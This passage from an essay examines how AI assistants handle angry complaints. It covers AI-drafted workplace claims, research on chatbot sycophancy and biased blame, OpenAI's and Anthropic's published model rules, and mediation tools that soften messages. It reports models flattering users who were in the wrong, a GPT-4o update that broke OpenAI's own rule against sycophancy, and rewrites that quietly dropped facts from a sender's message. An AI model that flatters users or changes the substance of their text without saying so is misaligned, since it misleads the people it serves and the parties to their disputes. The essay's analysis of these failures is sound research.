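- It directed people who could not claim unfair dismissal towards another type of claim, known as general protections.
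- It lowered the administrative, mental and emotional barriers that used to make some people give up before applying.
- It told people what steps to take and how likely they were to win, which gave them more confidence.

The lower emotional barrier is consistent with people needing less anger to complain when an assistant does much of the work, but Pivot did not measure anger.

A bigger caseload also doesn't show how many of the new claims were unjustified. Pivot found that AI improves access to justice but also encourages claims that are poorly evidenced or based on misunderstandings. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026) reports that one employer saw a nearly tenfold rise in contested dismissals since early 2024, and blamed AI. Such an employer can measure its legal bills more reliably than it can judge whether its earlier dismissals, which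 were harder to contest, were fair.

These findings seem to conflict with the Legal Ombudsman's research in England and Wales, in which AI more often steered people away from complaining about their lawyers. But the two bodies looked at different people. Pivot surveyed applicants who had already brought a case, so its survey missed anyone whom an assistant had talked out of claiming. Hall & Wilcox point out that, according to Pivot, AI influences people most before they apply. To measure that influence, researchers would also need to survey dismissed workers who never claimed.

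### The Commission's rules on using AI

The Fair Work Commission's guidance note *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026), which took effect on 20 October 2026, applies to anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a case. They must say when and how they used it and check that the document is correct and relevant. A witness statement or declaration must also rest on the witness's own knowledge and reflect the witness's own words.

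Hall & Wilcox add that a person has to do the checking, so people cannot use one AI tool to check another's output. The rules do not cover tools that people use only for spelling and grammar. If someone breaks the rules, the Commission may give the document less weight, order the person to pay costs or dismiss the case. But it has promised that disclosing AI use will not affect how it judges a document's merits if the person meets the requirements.

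The note would have helped Hoverd catch his missing clause, provided he had checked. It would have helped Wibmer and the woman in the bullying case much less, because their troubles began with emails to their employers. The rules apply to documents people lodge with the Commission, and by then an employer may have stopped replying or dismissed the employee. They also set no limit on length or anger, though the relevance requirement should discourage padding.

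The requirement that witnesses use their own words is a sensible protection for complainants. In van Nuenen's study, models that rewrote personal stories removed many of the events told as they happened. A tribunal can test a statement like "I opened the email at my desk and everyone was looking at me" much more easily than "The incident caused significant distress." Workers can still use AI to put events in order or find gaps, and then write the account themselves.

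The same rules apply to employers. *Human Resources Director* reports that those responding to grievances increasingly use AI to draft their replies. If an employee's AI writes a legalistic complaint and the employer's AI replies in the same style, the dispute could escalate without either side intending it.

### Evidence from the workers' side

Most accounts of AI-written grievances come from people who receive them or advise those who do. British surveys share this weakness. WorkNest surveyed more than 900 respondents, Gallagher 501 employers and Irwin Mitchell 200 HR professionals, all on the employers' side, and all three firms advise or insure employers. HR managers can say how long a grievance took to read, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the employee could have written one without AI. They also can't reliably tell which of the clear, short complaints they received were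 AI-written, so the AI-written ones they notice are likely to be the bad ones.

Lawyers' commentary has a similar slant, as the title of *Mopping up AI Slop* by Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara (2026) suggests. But Commission Members, who have no fees to gain, describe many of the same problems, so the slant doesn't make the commentary wrong. Tribunal decisions are also a skewed sample, because they leave out disputes in which an employee uses AI to write a good letter and the employer quickly corrects the problem.

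Pivot's survey of 408 applicants comes closest to evidence from workers, though it too covers only people whose disputes reached the Commission. Organisations that help workers have mostly offered advice rather than evidence. Legal Aid NSW, for example, warns that AI answers can sound right but be wrong, incomplete or misleading, and that people are responsible for checking them.

A union or advice charity could run a more informative study by randomly offering some members an assistant that helps them state the facts and the remedy they want, and offering others its usual template letter. It could then record how many complained, how long their letters were, whether the employer replied and what they obtained. Independent assessors would have to judge the strength of each grievance from the evidence, without seeing the letter. The study would include employees who gave up and show whether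 AI helped those with good complaints more than those with weak ones.

### Whether short grievances protect employees

In the English case CX v Secretary of State for Justice, which Owens quotes, Employment Judge Annand found the claimant's documents long, highly repetitive and hard to understand in places, and so thought the claimant had used AI. She said tribunals find it easier to follow people who make their points in their own words and in a single document.

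Her advice is good, but length and repetition are weak evidence of AI use. Distressed people wrote long, repetitive letters before chatbots existed. A judge or employer who treats such letters as AI-generated may take them less seriously and so penalise someone who wrote without AI.

Acas, the public body that publishes the code of practice for workplace grievances in Great Britain, has drafted a new code that asks for concise written grievances. BrightHR says the Acas proposals also favour early, informal resolution. Long documents do burden other workers. BrightHR reports that the backlog of unresolved individual tribunal claims has grown 55% in a year, and that some cases will not be heard until 2030. It also reports a hundredfold rise in applications for interim relief, an emergency measure used mainly in whistleblowing cases, and says people attribute this rise to AI. These urgent applications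 delay other hearings.

A request for brevity can help the complainant too. The woman in the Australian case would probably have done better with one page about the emails and the records. But bullying often consists of many small incidents that look trivial on their own. An employee who describes only the worst two may fail to show the pattern that made them bullying, and the employer may later ask why she never mentioned the others. People who find writing difficult will also struggle to be brief, because deciding what to leave out is harder than putting everything in, and many of them will turn to AI to decide what to cut.

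A rule on brevity helps both sides if the employer must still investigate an overlong grievance and may only ask for a summary. If the employer may set the grievance aside, the rule protects the employer, especially from employees who are upset or write badly. British tribunals can already raise or cut an award by up to 25% when one side unreasonably fails to follow the Acas code. Employers might therefore argue that an overlong grievance should reduce an employee's compensation, and the final code should rule that out. The English housing code is a better model on this point, because it counts an expression of dissatisfaction as a complaint "however made".

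An assistant can largely avoid the conflict between brevity and completeness by writing two documents. The first is a one-page letter that gives the main allegations, the person responsible, the remedy sought and a date for a reply. The second is a dated list of every incident, with one line for each and a note of any evidence. The employer can act on the letter, and the list keeps a record of the pattern for a later hearing.

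Informal resolution needs a similar precaution. A conversation might have settled Wibmer's quarrel in ten minutes, but the employee would have no record of it if the employer later denied making a promise. The employee can send a short email the same day summarizing the agreement, which an assistant can draft from the employee's notes.

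## How chat assistants respond to angry users, and what developers tell them to do

An assistant can fail angry users by trying to calm them when they only want an answer, or by telling them they are entirely right when they are partly at fault. OpenAI had to correct its models for both within a year. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's own rules forbade sycophancy. By early 2026 users were complaining that a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, kept telling them to calm down.

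### "Stop. Take a breath."

OpenAI replaced that model in March 2026. In its announcement of the new model, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company conceded that the old model's tone could feel "cringe" and that it sometimes made unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. The new model was supposed to use fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

That phrase is a plain example of soothing. It presupposes that the user is agitated. A tenant typing in capitals probably is, but one who asks a curt question about the lease may just be busy. Even when the tenant is angry, the instruction denies that anger the uptake Frye thought anger needs.

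OpenAI illustrated the change with the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant's answer began with the reassurance that "you're not broken, and it's not just you", although the user had not suggested being broken. GPT-5.3 Instant's answer began with the observation that many people struggle with dating there, including smart and attractive ones, usually not because anything is wrong with them. The first sentence is still reassurance, now in the third person, so OpenAI's claim that the new model jumps straight into the answer is not quite accurate.

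The rest of the new answer suggests that dating in San Francisco is harder for "high-quality people", tells the user that they tend to want authenticity and depth, and concludes that the trouble is "Not a personal failure". The old answer mentioned some habits the user might change, such as dating within too narrow a circle, while the new one attributes nearly everything to the city, timing and chance. So in the example OpenAI chose to advertise the change, the less soothing answer is arguably the more flattering one. A single pair of answers proves little about either model, but it shows that making an answer less soothing can make it more flattering. Telling the tenant that considerate tenants always get the worst service would be no more useful than telling the tenant to breathe.

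OpenAI's account also doesn't show how much the change helped people with grievances. The announcement gives figures for factual errors, including a 26.8% fall in hallucinations on questions in fields such as medicine and law when the model can search the web, but none for tone. OpenAI doesn't report how often either model told people to calm down, how many of those people were upset, or what they did next. The feedback OpenAI acted on is probably skewed too, because a user who took a breath as advised and deleted a rash message had no particular reason to write in about it. The dating example doesn't show how either model treats blame, because nobody in it has wronged the user.

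Lawsuits are one reason a company might want its models to check on anyone who sounds distressed. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to suicides and delusions. OpenAI has not said that the lawsuits led to the phrases users disliked. The connection is a guess, but a reasonable one, because missing a real crisis is far worse than annoying a customer.

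Still, anger about a boiler is poor evidence that a user is in crisis. An assistant can look for talk of self-harm, threats or hopelessness, and ask directly if it finds any, without treating capital letters as a warning sign. A tenant who writes that they can't go on like this may mean the cold or something much more serious. The assistant can briefly ask which they mean and still explain how to report the landlord.

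### Taking the user's side

The best-known research on the opposite failure is by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who released it as a preprint in October 2025 and published it in *Science* in March 2026. They compared the answers of 11 leading models with those of people and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

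In one test, Cheng and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some participants imagined themselves in a conflict, and others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and preferred it. A company that trains its models on users' ratings is therefore likely to make them more sycophantic unless it works to prevent this.

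The researchers also made the delivery more neutral while keeping the content of the answers the same, and it made no difference. The assistant's verdict on users' conduct distorted their judgement, and a friendly manner had no detectable further effect. So an assistant can tell the tenant that 19 days without heating sounds miserable without doing this kind of damage, provided it doesn't also call the agent a liar. Nor can a developer fix sycophancy by making the assistant sound colder.

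Whether it is bad to become less willing to apologise depends on who owes the apology. For a man who has read his girlfriend's messages, more confidence and less remorse are plainly harmful. But an employee whose manager has spread a false rumour about her might come to the chatbot half persuaded that she should apologise for making a fuss, and a little more confidence would do her good. Cheng and colleagues had only the participants' side of their real conflicts, so they could not tell for which participants the change was an improvement.

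### Deserved and undeserved support

The Reddit test has a related limitation because it includes only posters the forum judged to be in the wrong, so a model that told every user they were at fault would get a perfect score. The 51% is good evidence that models support people who do not deserve it, but it does not show whether they also withhold support from people who do. A developer who trained a model only to do well on this test might produce a terrible adviser for the tenant.

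*ELEPHANT*, another 2025 paper by Cheng and several of the same colleagues, comes closer to separating the two. The researchers presented the models with the same moral conflict from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong, so their support followed whoever was asking and couldn't have depended on the merits of the case. One could test an assistant the same way on the heating dispute by running the conversation once as the tenant and once as the agent, and seeing whether it consoled them both.

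Passing that test is not enough either, because a model that always sided with landlords would be consistent. The two parties may also supply different facts, in which case the assistant ought to answer differently. If the agent adds that the engineer came twice and found nobody in, that should change the assistant's view.

A proper test would use documented disputes, with evidence such as the lease, the appointment log and the messages, so that independent assessors could first decide which complaints were sound. Half of them would be. Suppose a model backed 90% of the sound complaints and 80% of the unsound ones. It would look supportive, and usually fair to people with sound complaints, but the 10-point difference would show that it hardly distinguished between the two groups. A model that backed 75% and 15% would fail to support more people who were right, but it would distinguish sound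 complaints from unsound ones much better. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the user only wants to send a bank a complaint letter that costs nothing, wrongly discouraging them may well be the worse mistake.

Evaluations of this kind for housing, banking or employment advice are scarce. Some tests include workplace wrongs, but with the user as the culprit.

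### Blame that depends on who did it

One of these tests, *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,298 scenarios in which the user describes having treated someone badly and asks whether the reaction was reasonable. In one, the user has taken money set aside for feeding bees over the winter, and tells a partner to trust the user's vision. The intimate scenarios range from financial control to mild violence, and the public ones include false accusations, bullying and taking credit for a colleague's work. The researchers gave each scenario to ten models twice, once from a man and once from a woman. Another model then scored the replies for features such as blame, empathy and punitive wording.

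The models were harsher on men. In the intimate scenarios, they blamed the user entirely 23 percentage points more often when the user was a man. Responses to women contained more empathy and more language that explained or excused their actions. The table shows how often five of the ten models blamed the user entirely in these scenarios.

| Model | Man did it | Woman did it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% |
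| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% |

The columns differ in more than the user's gender. Every couple was heterosexual, so when the wrongdoer changed from a man to a woman, the victim changed from a woman to a man. The models may have been judging men harshly, or treating wrongs against women as worse, or both. In the public scenarios only the wrongdoer's gender changed, and the gap in full blame fell to about 6 points. Si and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to less talk of insecurity and poor communication when the people aren't a couple, which may also be true. The scoring is also open to doubt, because Gemini-3-Pro, which scored the replies, was one of the models tested and could often have told the user's gender from what it was reading.

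The results also can't show which treatment was right. The scenarios were meant to be clear violations, so the models may have judged the men correctly and been too lenient with the women. Either way, the models assigned different blame for the same facts, which is what matters to the person who was mistreated. A man who complains to an assistant that his girlfriend controls his money might get more excuses on her behalf than a woman would get for a boyfriend who did the same. The assistant would then be reinterpreting the girlfriend's behavior with no basis in the dispute. This is only a prediction, because nobody in the study asked for advice as the victim.

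These figures seem to conflict with the research on sycophancy, since GPT-5.4 put the whole blame on the user in most cases, whether the user was a man or a woman. This may be partly because the models are newer, but I suspect the larger reason is that the narrators in these scenarios confess so clearly. People who have behaved badly usually tell the story in a way that makes them look better, and an angry user describing a quarrel with a former partner is likely to leave out the worst thing they said.

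### Whether anger changes the answer

An assistant might also give an angry user different information than it gives a calm user who asks the same question. Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, reports something similar in GPT-4. He wrote each of 52 questions in a neutral, a positive and a negative tone, gave all 156 versions to the model as it stood in March 2025, and concluded that it tended to "rebound" from a negative prompt to a neutral or positive answer, which he calls a "comfort mode".

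The study does not support that conclusion, let alone one about angry users. His negative prompts are mostly sceptical rather than angry. One of them says it is dubious that coffee improves concentration and asks GPT-4 to agree. He also had GPT-4 classify its own answers by whether they took an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question. An answer that coffee does help concentration would therefore count as positive whatever its tone.

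Bardol's numbers are also inconsistent. His abstract says about 14% of negative prompts got a negative answer, but his table gives 11.5%, and the text beside it gives 14 answers out of 52, or 27%. The figures in the abstract are those he reports for all 156 answers together. He says the effect of tone disappeared on sensitive subjects such as justice and drugs, but in his table for those subjects, the answers vary a great deal with the tone of the prompt.

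His question is still a good one, and it would not be hard to test. A researcher could write up the tenant's facts in calm, furious and despairing versions, and put each to several current models many times. Readers who did not know which version had produced each reply would then check whether it mentioned the council, the rent reduction and the need to keep records. If the furious version got breathing exercises and the calm one got the council's phone number, angry users would be missing out on practical help. They might instead get more urgent and more practical advice than calm users.

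### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Faithfulness is the foundation. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should understand what people want instead of following their instructions word for word.

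That principle could help or harm the tenant. Somebody who pastes in the angry draft and types "fix this" wants the heating repaired, and a model that infers this will keep the deadline. But a model could also infer that the tenant really wants to stay on good terms with the agent, and take the deadline out. The Spec warns, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs and risks paternalism.

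The same passage gives the example that "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email", and allows the model to raise this and help the user think it over. The model must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made. So it may ask the tenant whether "your firm is a joke" is worth keeping, but it may not quietly delete the line because it predicts the tenant will be grateful later.

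This is a sensible rule, and it fits Archer and Mills's argument, but the example is one-sided. People also regret emails that were too polite or that they never sent, and a model that has learned to look for regret only in angry drafts will advise only restraint. The passage later mentions that a user may recognise that a harder choice better serves their deeper commitments. For a tenant who hates confrontation, that could mean sending the complaint. A second example like this would have made the rule more balanced.

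Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticizes the new examples more broadly. He thinks that in many of them several considerations already point to the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. The angry email example seems to have this problem too, since hardly anyone would defend sending one's boss a midnight message full of insults. An email that is angry, accurate and possibly effective would be harder to judge.

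Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that another value, supporting human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That favours telling the tenant about the council over suggesting a walk. The value of honesty requires the model to be truthful about what it does, which favours listing the changes it has made to a letter.

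Care is harder to apply. It includes considering the circumstances of everyone affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The agent is one of the people affected, so a model could reasonably remove an insult for the agent's sake. But norms about how to address a letting agent are partly norms about who defers to whom, as Young and Calhoun would point out. If a model learned these norms from polite business correspondence, it might follow them and produce the soft rewrite, which includes a line hoping the agent is well.

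The model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Constantin adds that it can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. So if a tenant asks whether the agent has behaved badly, the model can answer, and it should say that two missed visits are a serious failure if they happened as described.

Most of OpenAI's Model Spec consists of defaults that users and app developers can change, with a smaller set of firm limits. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) had already explained the distinction in March. According to Mowshowitz, users have to override some defaults explicitly, while context alone can displace the weaker ones. So if the tenant says "keep it angry, I mean it", the assistant should keep the letter angry. Mowshowitz also describes several new pages on how to use memories and past conversations, which should inform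 an answer without overriding the details of the request. If the tenant mentioned in June that they liked the agent, for example, that remark should not turn a formal complaint in November into a friendly enquiry.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a constitution for its models in January 2026. It relies more on character and judgement than on rules, and Mowshowitz thinks the new Model Spec has widened the contrast between the two documents. But they agree a good deal on the points that concern an angry user.

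The constitution says Claude should care about users' well-being, including in the long term, and respect their right to make decisions within their own purview. As a guide to doing both, it offers humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. It says people generally see flattery and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. An angry letter to a letting agent is less dangerous than most such activities, so by this reasoning Claude should normally respect the tenant's choice of tone.

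The constitution's standard of honesty is stricter than most people's and rules out even white lies. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It can choose what to emphasise and put things kindly, but must not create a false impression, including by framing true statements selectively. These rules limit how Claude can reinterpret events for an angry user. Claude may tell the tenant that it does not know why nobody came, and that a missing part is one possibility. But without evidence, it must not call that the likely reason, even to make the tenant feel better.

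These standards apply to what Claude itself asserts. Writing a persuasive letter on someone's behalf is not lying, so Claude doesn't have to include the agent's side in the tenant's complaint. But Claude should not help deceive third parties, which counts against accusing the agent of a deliberate plot that the tenant has no evidence for.

Another passage says that if Claude declines to do all or part of a task, it should say so, and must not deliver a worse result while pretending otherwise. This forbids Claude from softening the letter on purpose. But a model may also turn two broken promises into a "mix-up" because it was trained to produce that kind of letter, just as the models in van Nuenen's study dropped causes and events without being asked to. The rule doesn't cover that loss, because the model isn't pretending.

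### The tenant's draft under both sets of rules

How the rules apply depends heavily on what the tenant asks for. The table covers five possible requests about the angry draft or the dispute behind it.

| The tenant's request | What both sets of rules favour | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct the spelling" | Correct it and keep the insults | Whether to mention that the insults may backfire |
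| "Make this more professional" | The firm rewrite, with a note of what has gone | Whether one sentence of anger should stay |
| "Should I send this?" | An honest opinion, then the tenant decides | How hard to argue if the tenant disagrees |
| "They're doing this on purpose, aren't they?" | Say that nothing in the account shows it | How far to offer other explanations |
| "Write to my agent about the heating" | A letter that serves the tenant's aim | What that aim is, and whether to ask first |

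The last request is the hardest to handle and probably the most common. Asking a question first respects the tenant's choice but adds a step for someone who is cold and tired. Writing the letter straight away is quicker, but the model then chooses the letter's aim. The assistant could address this by writing the firm version and offering to make it warmer or blunter, though neither document requires this. Softening a complete letter is easier than adding dates the assistant never asked for.

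The Spec and the constitution also leave open how to weigh the tenant's interests against each other. Concern for long-term well-being could justify protecting the relationship with an agent who will decide about the lease. It could equally justify a formal complaint, because a tenant who learns to put up with a cold flat may spend several winters in one. Both documents put weight on what users would endorse on reflection, the Spec in its angry email example and the constitution in its discussion of people who come to rely on Claude. An assistant can only guess what users would endorse, and Ford and Troy's research on reappraisal gives some reason to doubt that the calmest state of mind is also the wisest.

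The position changes if the letting agency supplies the assistant. Newsroom America reports that under the Spec, developers direct applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within those constraints. Anthropic lets companies restrict what Claude does for their customers, but not turn it against the customers' interests, and Claude has to tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. A company could presumably instruct either model to be calm and friendly, but an instruction to talk tenants out of valid complaints would break Anthropic's rule. An assistant could also be always sympathetic and never lie, but never mention the complaints procedure. Anthropic's constitution gives a general principle but doesn't say whether this would count as restricting help or as working against the tenant.

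### Whether models follow the rules

Models often fall short of the behavior that developers' written rules describe. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* audited 16 models against developers' published rules in 2025 and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The clearest example relevant to angry users is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which broke OpenAI's existing rule against sycophancy.

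Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has tested for a behaviour it promised. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of a coding model whose published safety report did not clearly test whether it paused for approval when it should. Evaluations can also miss how people use a product, particularly in very long conversations. A dispute with a landlord may run for weeks in the same chat, while the user gets angrier and the assistant reads only one side. A single-message test would not show whether the assistant had gradually come to share the user's view of the landlord.

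The rule on angry emails would be fairly easy to test. A developer could give its model several hundred drafts, some rash and some justified, with different instructions about tone, and publish how often the model changed the substance without flagging the change. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the new Spec. Housing advisers, union representatives and ombudsman staff could send OpenAI the drafts.

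## Software that softens or filters messages between the parties to a dispute

A tenant who dislikes a chat assistant's polite draft can delete it and send an angry one. Users have less choice when the softening is built into the channel, such as a dispute website, co-parenting app or company phone line, because someone else has usually decided to put it there. Some of these systems only make suggestions to the sender, while others change what the recipient hears or keep the complaint from reaching a person. Critics objected decades ago to people softening or filtering messages between parties.

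### Cooling people out

Felstiner and colleagues wrote of lawyers who "cool out" clients with consumer complaints. The phrase comes from confidence tricksters. In *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), the sociologist Goffman described how, after a gang had taken a victim's money, one member sometimes stayed behind to console him so that he would go home quietly instead of going to the police. Goffman thought ordinary businesses did much the same. A restaurant hostess pacifies diners after bad service. A large shop has a complaints department, and it needs to placate people more than a gang does because it can't leave town.

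Goffman described methods that software can copy. A manager may listen patiently, knowing that a complaint tends to weaken once the customer has fully expressed it. Staff may also stall, so that the customer never has a target for their anger. Staff avoid feeling guilty by telling themselves that complaints are "a sign of bile, not a sign of injury". A customer who refuses to be pacified can complain formally to someone who must take notice, as the tenant would by going to the council.

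Goffman offered examples but no measurements, and his concept is very broad. He counted pensions and court settlements as consolation, so by his definition a shop that gives a full refund has also cooled the customer out. But it matters a great deal to a complainant whether consolation comes with a remedy or replaces it.

In *Harmony Ideology* (1990), the anthropologist Laura Nader described a Zapotec village in Mexico whose people presented themselves as peaceful and ready to compromise, partly to keep the state out of their affairs. She also argued that colonial authorities and missionaries had promoted the same ideal of harmony to keep people in order. She later made a similar criticism of the American movement to settle disputes out of court, which she said put getting along ahead of justice. In her account, weaker people can adopt harmony to protect themselves, but stronger people can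 also prescribe it to control them.

Trina Grillo, a law professor, applied this kind of criticism to divorce in *The Mediation Alternative* (1991). Some American courts required parents to try mediation before a judge would hear a dispute over their children. Grillo argued that mediators discouraged talk of blame and past wrongs, and treated women's anger as an obstacle to agreement. A mother could leave feeling selfish for holding out, without hearing a judge confirm that her husband had wronged her. Frenkel (2021), in *The Grillo Effect at Thirty*, notes that earlier critics had worried about poor and minority disputants, and about society's need for courts to state public norms. When a tenant settles privately over a cold flat, for instance, the next tenant learns nothing from the settlement.

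Grillo's colleague Joshua Rosenberg soon replied with *In Defense of Mediation*. He argued that most of her worst stories came from a hybrid process in which the mediator also advised the judge, whereas an ordinary mediator can withhold nothing except her approval. He cited research in which parents who went through compulsory mediation were twice as likely to be satisfied as parents who went to court without it, and were also more likely to keep to what they had agreed. Mediation took about three hours on average and saved money for the parents and the state. Rosenberg also complained that Grillo found fault with mediators whether they allowed anger or prevented it.

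These are large advantages for a parent who would otherwise spend her savings on a hearing. The evidence on compliance is more persuasive than the evidence on satisfaction, because someone who has been successfully cooled out is also satisfied. Rosenberg's distinction also applies to software. A suggestion to calm down is less worrying from a system that has no control over the outcome than from one run by the bank that will decide whether to refund the money.

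### Rephrasing messages in online dispute resolution

*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a prototype chat platform for small disputes, such as those over debts and faulty goods. If a party's message contains an inflammatory term, or the party asks for help, GPT-4 writes a milder version. The sender can send that version, edit it or send the original. The researchers decided against sending rewrites automatically, partly because they doubted it was fair to put words in someone's mouth.

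Their prompt instructed GPT-4 to keep the content but make the message "less confrontational and more encouraging for an amicable settlement". These instructions can conflict, because a sender who is ready to go to court may not want to encourage a settlement. The three examples they published show this conflict.

| The original message | GPT-4's version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| I told you about the leak weeks ago and you did nothing. Fix it or I will see you in court. | A reminder about the leak, and a hope for a solution before legal action | The demand becomes a hope, and "you did nothing" disappears |
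| You have not repaid the $1,000 I lent you. We are done. | The money has not been repaid, and "as friends" they should discuss it | The friendship that the sender ended is back |
| I told you about the tree on 3 April. It was still there on the 15th, so I cut it down. This is your fault. | The sender noticed the tree on 3 April, and timely action could have avoided the situation | The blame survives, but the date of the warning does not |

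The change to the tree message is the most damaging. The sender's case depends on having warned the neighbour, but in GPT-4's version the sender only noticed the tree on that date and then "addressed" the issue in some unspecified way. Westermann and colleagues thought the model appeared to keep the important elements of a message, but their own examples contradict this. Senders can correct such errors if they spot them, but most people in the British study of political writing left the AI's paragraphs unchanged.

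The disputes were fictitious and no real parties used the system, so there is no evidence yet that it helps anyone settle. A trial would need to compare it with a platform that already settles most of its cases, such as PARLe-OPC, which handles consumer disputes online in Quebec and settles 70% of them, 45% by negotiation and 25% with a mediator. Rewriting messages would have to improve on a rate like that without leading complainants to accept less.

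Westermann and colleagues cite one piece of evidence from real users. When Twitter asked people to reconsider an offensive reply, 34% either revised it or did not send it. Both results were a success for Twitter, but they are close to opposites in a dispute, because a revised complaint may still get a boiler repaired and an unsent one will not.

LLMediator can also write messages as a mediator. In one example, a tenant says she reported a leak five weeks ago and the landlord says he never heard about it. GPT-4 suggested that there might be a misunderstanding, much like the "mix-up" in the tenant's soft letter, and then asked her when and how she had told him. This is a good question because a dated text message would settle whether she had. In another example, GPT-4 told a seller that the packaging was partly to blame for a broken camera, which the researchers recognised as taking sides.

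*Robots in the Middle* (2024), a later paper by Jinzhe Tan, Westermann and others, compared mediation messages written by language models and by people for 50 invented disputes. Evaluators who didn't know which were which rated the models' messages as good as or better than the people's in 84% of cases. This is encouraging for AI mediators, but the evaluators judged how suitable the messages looked, not what either party eventually got.

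### The best evidence for rephrasing

The strongest experiment on suggested rephrasing, reported in *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle et al., 2023), paired Americans who disagreed about gun control and had them chat online. In some pairs, a language model offered one person other ways to word a message before they sent it. A suggestion might first restate what the other person had said, or make the same point more politely. The sender could accept, edit or ignore it.

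The suggestions improved the tone of the conversations and how highly participants rated them. They also made participants more willing to respect an opponent's right to argue for their views, but did not shift opinions on gun policy. This result, from real conversations between people who disagreed, counts against the fear that softer wording changes people's beliefs without their noticing.

However, nobody in these chats owed the other person anything, so a chat succeeded completely if both people kept their opinions and left with a better impression of each other. A tenant without heating who has an equally pleasant conversation with the letting agent still needs the heating fixed. Saguy and colleagues found that friendly talk led the weaker group to expect fairer treatment than it received. An experiment on disputes would have to record whether the better conversation led to a repair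 or a refund.

*SpeakSoftly* (2026) applies the idea to couples who argue by text message. It helps during the argument, since most earlier tools help people prepare for a conflict or reflect on it afterwards. Partners have much to gain from a better conversation itself, so the political results probably apply more directly to them than to tenants.

### Tone checkers for separated parents

Separated parents may have to write to each other for years, and several companies sell apps for this. The apps usually keep a record of messages that neither parent can alter, and a few also check the language. OurFamilyWizard has two such features: ToneMeter, which highlights phrases that could cause conflict, and Writing Assistant, which offers a calmer version. According to OurFamilyWizard's *Tonemeter & Writing Assistant*, parents can ignore both features, and the other parent never sees what ToneMeter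 flags. The available tones are considerate, casual, neutral, direct and professional. The direct tone is useful to someone with a complaint because it allows calm wording without added warmth.

The company says that Writing Assistant does not change a message's meaning or delete important details, but gives no test results to support this. It also encourages parents to focus on solutions instead of problems, which is close to what Grillo disliked in mediators. Suppose a father has brought his daughter home two hours late on three Sundays. If the mother writes, "Can we agree on a reliable time?", she may solve the problem, but a court that later reads the exchange will not learn that he was late. She can protect herself by including both the lateness and the request: "You brought Ella home two hours late on 1, 8 and 15 March. Please have her back by 5pm this Sunday."

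Courts read these exchanges. OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter AI*, which describes an earlier test version, advertised the tool partly as a way to "keep a clean record" in case parents return to court. OurFamilyWizard's *How do I use Writing Assistant?* states that the company keeps no log of who used the tool and that only the final message enters the record. This is fair for most parents, since an angry draft does no harm if it is never sent. It is more troubling when one parent is abusive, because someone who uses messages to monitor or intimidate a former partner could have the software make every one of them courteous. A judge would then see only what looks like a patient parent asking reasonable questions.

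Irving (2024), in *Post-Separation Parenting Apps in the Context of Family Violence*, studied 33 mothers who reported abuse through parenting apps. The apps had benefited 24 of them, for example by reducing stress, and had made things worse for nine. Ten of the 24 said the apps had reduced unwanted interactions, especially offensive language. One wrote that her former partner was far more careful because the app barred expletives, flagged threats and prevented him from deleting messages. Another mother's former partner got round the filter by sending his insults as screenshots.

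Five of the nine mothers in the other group said the father used the permanent record to create a false picture of one or both parents. One received a lovely Mother's Day message from a man she described as her abuser. She believed he had sent it to upset her, and that a court would think her crazy for objecting. A tone checker would not have flagged the message. *Words Like Knives* (2025) argues that the same dialogue can be hostile or harmless depending on the history of the relationship, and that models should take that history into account. But separated parents would often give different histories, and the software would have to choose between them.

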